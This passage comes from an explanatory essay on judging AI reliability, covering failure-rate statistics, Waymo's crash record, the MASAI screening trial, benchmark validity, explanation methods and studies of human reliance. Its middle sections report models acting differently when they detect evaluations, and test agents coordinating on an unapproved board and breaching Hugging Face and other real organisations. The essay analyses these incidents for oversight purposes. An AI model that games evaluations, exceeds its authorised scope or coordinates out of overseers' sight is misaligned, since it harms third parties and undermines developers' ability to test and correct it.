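| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
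| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Ten failures a day would hardly matter if they were badly formatted spreadsheets, but would end the product if they were deleted customer databases. To rule out more than ten a day, the developer needs about three million failure-free trials that represent the agent's real work. If a person spent two minutes checking each result, that would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people.

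The rule also assumes that the checkers recognise every failure. If they notice only a share d of the failures, n trials with no observed failures put the upper bound on the true failure rate at 3/(d × n). If they notice half, the developer needs twice as many trials, or six million. An agent that does a task badly but reports success makes d smaller, and the developer seldom knows by how much.

### Waymo's record

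The Google fleet that Kalra and Paddock discussed had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. That project became the taxi service Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Few AI systems have a public record this large.

Driverless taxis are hard to compare with human drivers because taxis work late at night in busy districts, where people crash more. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore built a benchmark matched by place, hour and day of the week. They compared the crashes that Waymo had to report to federal regulators over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, with police records from the same counties in Arizona, California and Texas. They used traffic data to work out how much people drove in each place at each time. They calculated that human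 drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as local drivers on average.

| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with the matched benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77% to 88% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 86% fewer | 80% to 93% fewer |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer | 78% to 100% fewer |

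The study passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), but its researchers work for the company. Their choices also affect the result. People do not report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo's standard benchmark for injury crashes adds an estimate for the missing 32 per cent. Dropping that correction would change the reduction in Waymo's own running figures from 82 to about 74 per cent, so the correction cannot explain most of the reduction.

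The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, leaving out duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found an advantage for Waymo, whose cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, a figure based on 64 crashes. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data show a larger advantage in San Francisco, but they cover injuries and use a benchmark adjusted for the busier streets where its cars drive.

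The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and about a quarter of the time they would cause none by chance, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would show little. Waymo says that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. It is reasonable to expect that cars with far fewer serious injuries will also kill fewer people, but that is an inference from injury crashes to fatal ones.

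Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish their miles. A company with a bad record has less reason to publish them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, so the figures don't show how safe the cars would be on a mountain road in winter.

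A track record also holds only while the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, notes in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo updates its software and moves into new cities, so the miles driven in 2023 are evidence about a somewhat different service from the current one. Steady results over several years make it less likely that an ordinary update will undo the advantage, but they cannot rule out one bad update.

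Within those limits, the crash record is excellent evidence, in part because it covers the whole car and not just the driving software. On 31 May 2025 a wheel came off a Waymo in Austin, and the passenger suffered a minor injury. Understanding AI considered this arguably the clearest case of Waymo's own fault among 45 serious crashes. Someone who understood the driving software perfectly would not have predicted the crash, but it still counts against Waymo's record.

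### The MASAI trial

Waymo's passengers choose their cars, so researchers have to adjust for the resulting differences afterwards. In medicine, researchers can assign people to groups at random. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this to compare AI-supported breast screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University explains that an AI system gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

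HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual double reading. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a harder test than counting the cancers a system finds, because a system can raise that count just by flagging harmless tumours, whereas missed cancers make women ill.

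There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases compared with 93. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12 per cent reduction, but with so few cases, chance could easily produce such a gap. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to nearly a fifth more. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, accordingly present the trial as one of non-inferiority, and it showed that screening with AI was not worse than screening without it by more than a margin fixed in advance.

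That result is useful because the new procedure needs less of the radiologists' time. Earlier reports from the trial showed 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected at screening, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Screening correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer in both groups, 98.5 per cent, according to epocrates.

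Screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 against 262), but the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the women, who would then have been treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up could distinguish the two kinds.

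MASAI avoided the problem in the pneumonia project because the researchers tested what happens when a hospital acts on the system's output. If the AI had sent dangerous cancers to a single reader who missed them, those cancers would have shown up as interval cancers. MASAI is the kind of controlled trial that Spiegelhalter puts in his third phase. But the researchers tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced Swedish radiologists. A clinic that buys another product, or lets beginners read alone, is using a combination the trial did not test.

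### Tests that measure something else

Developers of language models rely largely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark score is useful only if it reflects the quality the benchmark is named for. Psychologists call this construct validity, a concern they developed through long arguments over intelligence tests. If a test of "reasoning" uses puzzles that appear in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing their solutions.

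For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers assess 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many were meant to measure qualities such as reasoning or safety, which have no agreed definition. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, a reader cannot tell whether a model that scores two points higher is better or happened to get questions that suited it. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will often score anywhere from 76 to 84.

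A benchmark with these faults can still be useful. If a model fails simple arithmetic, its owner has learned something important, even if the word "reasoning" is vague. The faults matter most when a developer uses a high score as a reason to release a model.

A test can also mislead even when it uses the right task, because a system may do the task by a shortcut. John Zech and colleagues found a clear case in 2018 when they trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from different hospitals. At one hospital system, 34 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent in a collection from another institution. The networks could identify where an X-ray came from with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, which made a shortcut possible. Ranking every X-ray by its origin, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of about 0.86.

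A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on those from a third. The higher score had depended partly on the network identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Testing at the third hospital exposed this problem, whereas more X-rays from the first two would only have measured the inflated score more precisely. Testers therefore learn more from varying the conditions than from repeating the same ones many times, although they have to guess which variations matter.

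A language model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. When a student defines a rhyme scheme correctly, a teacher can usually assume that she can also recognise and write one, because people tend to misunderstand concepts in familiar ways that exam questions detect. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether this assumption holds for models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. In one exchange, GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

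The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes, but testers still face the same difficulty. Exams designed for people test a small sample of what they know and rely on human consistency to infer the rest. For a machine, testers have to check separately whether it can define a concept, recognise examples of it and use it, until they have evidence that one ability predicts the others.

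### Conditions that change and models that notice tests

The hospital's ranking tool became less accurate when more of its patients were children. An agent that works well can cause a similar change in the cases it handles. Suppose the agent with ten million tasks a day fails once in a million ordinary tasks, but once in a thousand when it has an administrator's password. If one task in 10,000 involves such a password, the agent will fail about 11 times a day. If customers come to like the agent and give it the password for one task in a hundred, it will fail about 110 times a day. A sample taken before release could not have contained this new pattern of use.

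Attackers make rare failures more likely, because they look for the inputs that cause them. A weakness that appears in one random request out of ten million does little harm until someone posts the request online, where others can copy it.

The conditions in which agents work are especially hard to reproduce in tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that results vary more when a test covers a whole system rather than a single model, and more still when it covers several agents working together.

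A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people and 0.5 for guessing. The models did best on transcripts of an agent at work, the setting where a failure can do the most damage.

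Later in 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a varied set of tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. Part of the improvement therefore depended on the models' awareness of being tested, and a developer who relied only on the 0.4 per cent figure would have expected too few covert actions outside tests.

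By 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested had begun to keep evaluators from reaching conclusions. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 that February, Apollo tested an early version of the model but declined to give a formal assessment. The model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without a lot more work. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has since written in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

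If a model acts differently in tests than in use, running more trials does not solve the problem. Three million clean trials show that its failure rate in tests is below one in a million, but they do not show its failure rate in use. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by copying real tasks, but the copies will have to be closer as the model gets better at spotting differences. Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour, because a model that solves a hard problem in a test can solve it, whatever it noticed about the setting. If it fails, the tester has to consider whether it could have done better.

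### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went beyond the test's limits and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the episode in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved shared board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

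Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. People at both companies had assumed that whatever happened in their tests would stay there.

The rule of three needs independent trials, and the messages between OpenAI's agents cast doubt on that independence. If 1,200 agents run the same model and can write to each other, an idea that one of them finds can spread to hundreds, so 700 failures may have a single origin. The same applies to good results. If the agents had posted nothing on the message board that week, a tester might have recorded 1,200 clean trials and put the failure rate below 1 in 400, even though the evidence would have been much closer to that from one trial.

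Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks to serve any long-term goal beyond the task itself, so these incidents should not be read as signs of a hidden plan. That evidence comes from evaluations, which can therefore provide reassurance about one kind of danger as well as reveal problems, although the owners of the breached systems will still care more about the breach than about the AI's goal.

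Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed on 28 September, the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The failure rate and test methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was worse than its predecessors or the company had become stricter.

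Either way, the case shows a use of testing to which the objections above hardly apply. A developer needs an enormous number of representative trials to show that failures are rare, but a few failures are enough to show that they happen. If the model could tell that it was being tested and still exceeded its instructions, there is even more reason to expect it to do so in use. Tests therefore give better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. A test result can stop a release only if the company is prepared to act on it, and OpenAI's recent experience had given it a strong reason to do so.

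### Monitoring after release

Many developers would answer that this asks too much of testing before release. No laboratory can assemble three million representative tasks, but the agent's customers supply that many within hours. Monitoring the agent in use solves the problem of making the sample representative, because the sample consists of the real cases. Waymo's record comes from such monitoring, and Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that adapt as this kind of evidence comes in.

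A careful developer can also limit the number of failures by releasing the agent gradually. Suppose it first gives the agent 1 per cent of the work, or 100,000 tasks a day. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, staff will see about 100 failures on the first day and can stop, whereas a full release would have produced 10,000. If the agent works flawlessly, it will have completed three million tasks in 30 days, and the developer can widen the release with evidence that laboratory tests could not provide. Waymo expanded in a similar way, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023.

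This answer is right for many products, but it depends on somebody noticing the failures. People notice car crashes, but a bank's records don't show that a loan was wrongly refused. What agents do can be just as hard to observe. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI was testing its own agents at the time, but it did not establish until 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack. Developers can monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work, though this method also has weaknesses.

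Calculating a failure rate also requires counting how often the system is used. IIHS, whose study was favourable to Waymo, concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Its researchers had to discard hundreds of duplicate records and judge case by case which crashes a person would have reported. No comparable public system collects both incidents and the number of tasks for AI agents.

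Monitoring finds failures by letting them happen. That is acceptable when each failure is small and somebody can correct it, such as a misfiled invoice. It is a poor way to learn whether an agent will attack a hospital's network or help someone make a weapon, because the first observation is the harm that monitoring was supposed to prevent. The people harmed may also never have agreed to take part, as with Hugging Face, which was not a customer in OpenAI's test.

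Frequent updates create another problem that more monitoring cannot solve. If the developer replaces its model every two months and takes the first month to collect its three million clean tasks, it can rely on them for only one month. It could apply the old record to the new model if it knew that the update had not affected whatever kept failures rare, but it cannot learn this from a record of successes.

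## Explanations and how people rely on them

A system's track record shows how often it is right, but a credit officer using it has to decide whether to accept its next answer. Many researchers have therefore tried to attach an explanation to each decision, hoping that people will accept the sound decisions and reject the others. This works only if the explanation matches what the model computed and people judge better after reading it, and experiments have cast doubt on both conditions.

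### Two ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose the bank keeps its cut-off at a predicted default risk of one third, and its model predicts a 44 per cent risk for one applicant, compared with an average of 20 per cent. For simplicity, assume the model uses only her income, which is low, and her payment record, which is poor. She asks how much each raised her predicted risk.

A common answer uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built it into SHAP, a popular software tool, in 2017. In a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

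φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the rest have values from other applicants. The formula is equivalent to adding her values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes.

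| Details taken from this applicant | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Income only | 26% |
| Payment record only | 30% |
| Both | 44% |

Her income adds 6 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its share is the mean, 10 points. Her payment record adds 10 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its share is 14. Together they account for the 24-point difference between her risk and the average.

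These shares don't show how the two inputs work together. Separately, they add 6 and 10 points. The other 8 of the 24 points come from the combination, and the method splits them evenly. A different model that simply added 10 points for her income and 14 for her payments would produce the same explanation. But if her income were replaced with other applicants' incomes, her average risk would be 30 per cent under the first model, low enough for a loan, and 34 per cent under the second, just too high. The shares also depend on the comparison group, and would change if the bank compared her only with people it had accepted. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets of inputs, so software often has to estimate the shares.

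Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different kind of explanation in 2017, the counterfactual, which tells people what would have changed the decision. A program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would get her the loan:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 1/3

Here x is her data, x′ is the changed data, f(x′) is the predicted risk, and d measures the size of the change. The bank might tell her, "With an income of €2,600 a month instead of €2,200, you would have received the loan." Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering the new income.

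A counterfactual explanation gives a refused loan applicant a target but little idea of how the model works. Usually several changes would have been enough, such as €400 more income or two fewer missed payments, and the bank's choice of distance measure, d, determines which counts as smallest. The explanation also describes a change in her data, and making that change in real life may alter other data the model uses. If she earns the extra €400 by changing jobs, a model that also counts years with the same employer might refuse her again.

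### When explanations do not match the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced its output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned. The maps from some methods changed, as they should, but other methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned, yet a doctor who saw similar highlighting on an X-ray might have found it convincing.

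Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could deliberately make explanation tools give misleading results. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, feed a model many altered versions of a person's data and measure how its output changes. These versions often look unlike any real person's data, and the researchers built models that detected the difference. The models used only race or gender to decide real cases, including those of German credit applicants, but used a harmless feature for the altered ones. The tools then mostly identified the harmless feature as the reason for the decisions. The method worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

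The attack takes deliberate effort, so it is not evidence that explanations are usually false. It matters for regulators because they cannot rely on an explanation from a company that has something to hide. Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which may also not match their computation.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read directly. She argues in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a separate explanation cannot match the model in every case, because an explanation that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader does not know which.

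Rudin also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate than readable ones, at least when the inputs are meaningful in themselves, such as income, age and past offences. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which teams had to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best opaque models they could build.

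Critics usually object that readable models are less accurate on other problems. Nobody has a short list of rules that identifies tumours in images or answers questions in English as well as a large neural network does. Even on tabular data the result varies, as the readable models for pneumonia showed. If a readable model made one more mistake per hundred decisions, a bank with 100,000 applications a year would make 1,000 more mistakes. Rudin can answer that people who can read the model will correct some errors they would otherwise miss, but the bank would have to show that these corrections make up for the extra mistakes.

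Readability may not have that effect. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow it more closely when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The participants were online volunteers, while the doctors and credit analysts Rudin has in mind would have more time and a better idea of what to look for. For loans and similar decisions, Rudin is still right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model.

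### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's Explainable AI programme assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, which Rudin disputes. It funded eleven teams to develop models that were easier to explain without losing much accuracy. Gunning and Aha write that the teams had to test the results on users. Some people used the new system with its explanations, some used it without explanations, and some used it with only part of the explanations. A control group used an ordinary opaque system. This design separates the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of a better model.

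About 12,700 people took part in the programme, most of them online without supervision. Its managers reported in a 2021 retrospective that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and explanations that took too much effort to interpret could reduce it. The managers also found that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and that an explanation's effectiveness could change over time. They concluded that no single approach works for everyone, because different users need different explanations.

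The finding on preference is weak evidence that users' trust was appropriate. The finding on wrong answers would be much more valuable if it held generally, because users need help resisting wrong answers. But it came from particular teams using their own tasks and systems, and later experiments have often found the opposite.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

To test whether explanations lead to appropriate reliance, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the machine. They therefore ask for a first decision, show the machine's advice and let people change their minds. The advice matters only when it differs from the first decision, which gives two rates:

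switching rate = (started wrong, then switched to correct advice) / (started wrong and received correct advice)

resisting rate = (started right, then resisted wrong advice) / (started right and received wrong advice)

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, distinguishes between relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who accepted all of an AI's advice would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second.

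Suppose credit officers decide 1,000 applications. They get 700 right on their own, and the model gets 800 right. Suppose also that explanations raise the officers' switching rate from 50 to 65 per cent and lower their resisting rate from 70 to 50 per cent.

| First decision and advice | Cases | Finally right without explanations | Finally right with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 | 600 |
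| Officer wrong, model right | 200 | 100 | 130 |
| Officer right, model wrong | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 770 | 780 |

The explanations made the officers more willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong, but the bank would see ten more correct decisions and might conclude that the officers' judgement had improved. If the economy changed and the model got only 600 cases right, with 100 cases in the second row and 200 in each of the last two, the same explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from 690 to 665. The officers would have got 700 right alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* therefore warns against equating changes in reliance with changes in decision quality.

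*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they listed important features, but resisted wrong advice less often than with no explanation at all. The margins of error were wide, and the fall in resistance could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 per cent. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite pattern among 126 people classifying images. Explanations shown with the model's confidence made them better at resisting wrong advice but less likely to adopt correct advice. The effects of explanations therefore vary too much for a single verdict, and a study that reports only one of the two rates can make almost any design look good.

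### Experiments with language models

Language models can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 308 American adults answered factual questions that most people get wrong. They had help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation and some with links to sources.

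| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations from a chatbot made people agree more with its answers, whether correct or wrong. Sources alone made people agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, the chatbot answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half.

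*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for AI advice based on more than one kind of input. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of people following correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Overall, people relied on the advice slightly more appropriately, but the researchers found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

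In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues propose a model in which people judge a system's trustworthiness from cues because they cannot observe it. A judgement is accurate only if relevant cues are available and people notice them and use them properly. A fluent explanation is easy to notice, but it is a poor cue if the explanations for right and wrong answers are equally fluent. A contradiction is a better cue because it is more common when the answer is wrong.

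Warnings have not solved the problem either. In another experiment in the same review, 400 people worked on logic questions and estimated quantities in images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but none generally made reliance more appropriate, and some people became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately.

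Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice. Participants tended to report relying on the AI more if they used its explanations and less if they used the underlying evidence. These are only correlations, and people who already doubted the AI may have gone looking for evidence.

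### Trials with doctors

In one trial, doctors often failed to benefit from a language model when it was right, although they could question it in ordinary language and their knowledge should make them better at spotting a bad explanation. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work on written cases with or without the model, in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 without it, not a statistically significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

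A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors rely too much on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average and the others 84.9 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Hospitals should expect errors in far fewer than half of cases, so the 14-point difference does not predict the harm in practice. But the trial shows that trained doctors who are free to ignore a model can still adopt its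 mistakes.

The best evidence for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 real cases with scans. One group had no AI. The other three each saw a different form of GPT-4's output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a single diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

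Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors using the reasoning to catch errors, but their figures only partly support that explanation. About 30 per cent of radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 25 to 31 per cent of those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation. The reasoning therefore did not help them resist wrong advice any more than a bare answer did. Radiologists who saw the lists did much worse, with 63 to 80 per cent following the top suggestion when it was wrong, perhaps because five named options seemed to cover every possibility.

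Part of the gain may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. It disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where every version of the output was equally right or wrong, but this also removed cases in which the format could have made a difference. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after a biased answer from a model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not undo the effect.

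Telling people how reliable an AI system is may help them more than giving reasons for its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three cases. Half the doctors also learned the model's accuracy on a benchmark and saw a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that all of them tend to make.

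Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

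### The earlier experiments

Research on simpler models had already found much of this. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a study in which more than 1,500 online workers judged the tone of reviews or answered law school admission test questions. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each could in principle correct the other's mistakes. People improved when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but adding explanations produced no significant further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

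One way to reduce overreliance on AI is to make people think before they accept its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to ask for the suggestion, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy thinking hard. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

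In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people accept an AI's wrong answers to save effort. Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes when they made errors quick to spot, but not on easy mazes, where checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly suggests that users of language models may skip checking when it demands more time and attention than they have. Explanations are therefore useful when they make an answer easier to check than to work out, which isn't possible for many medical and lending decisions.

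A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small effect. Teams gained when the people alone were better than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, and results differed a great deal between tasks, so the average does not predict how a particular hospital or bank would fare. It is still a reason not to assume that adding a person and an explanation to a good model will improve its decisions.

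### Contesting, debugging and accounting for decisions

These experiments test only whether explanations help people decide when to follow a model. The refused applicant can use an explanation to find errors in her data. If she learns that her payment record added 14 points to her risk, and the missed payments were someone else's, she can have the record corrected. If her true record is about average, her risk falls to about 26 per cent and she gets the loan. The explanation would help her even if it did not make the credit officer more accurate, which is also why the law gives applicants a right to one.

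Engineers use explanations in a similar way. The last question on Gunning's list for DARPA was how a user can correct an error. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, deliberately trained a poor model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw a sample of its results, 10 trusted it. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 did. These students had the time and training to study a few cases, unlike a credit officer with 2.4 minutes for each application.

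Snow, however, is easy to recognise as a bad reason. In a later study, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods were ineffective at revealing false patterns when users did not know in advance what to look for, especially when the pattern was hard to see, such as a slight blur. The pneumonia team feared this kind of pattern when it decided not to use its network. Explanations help engineers confirm a suspected problem, but they are much less reliable for showing that a model has no problems.

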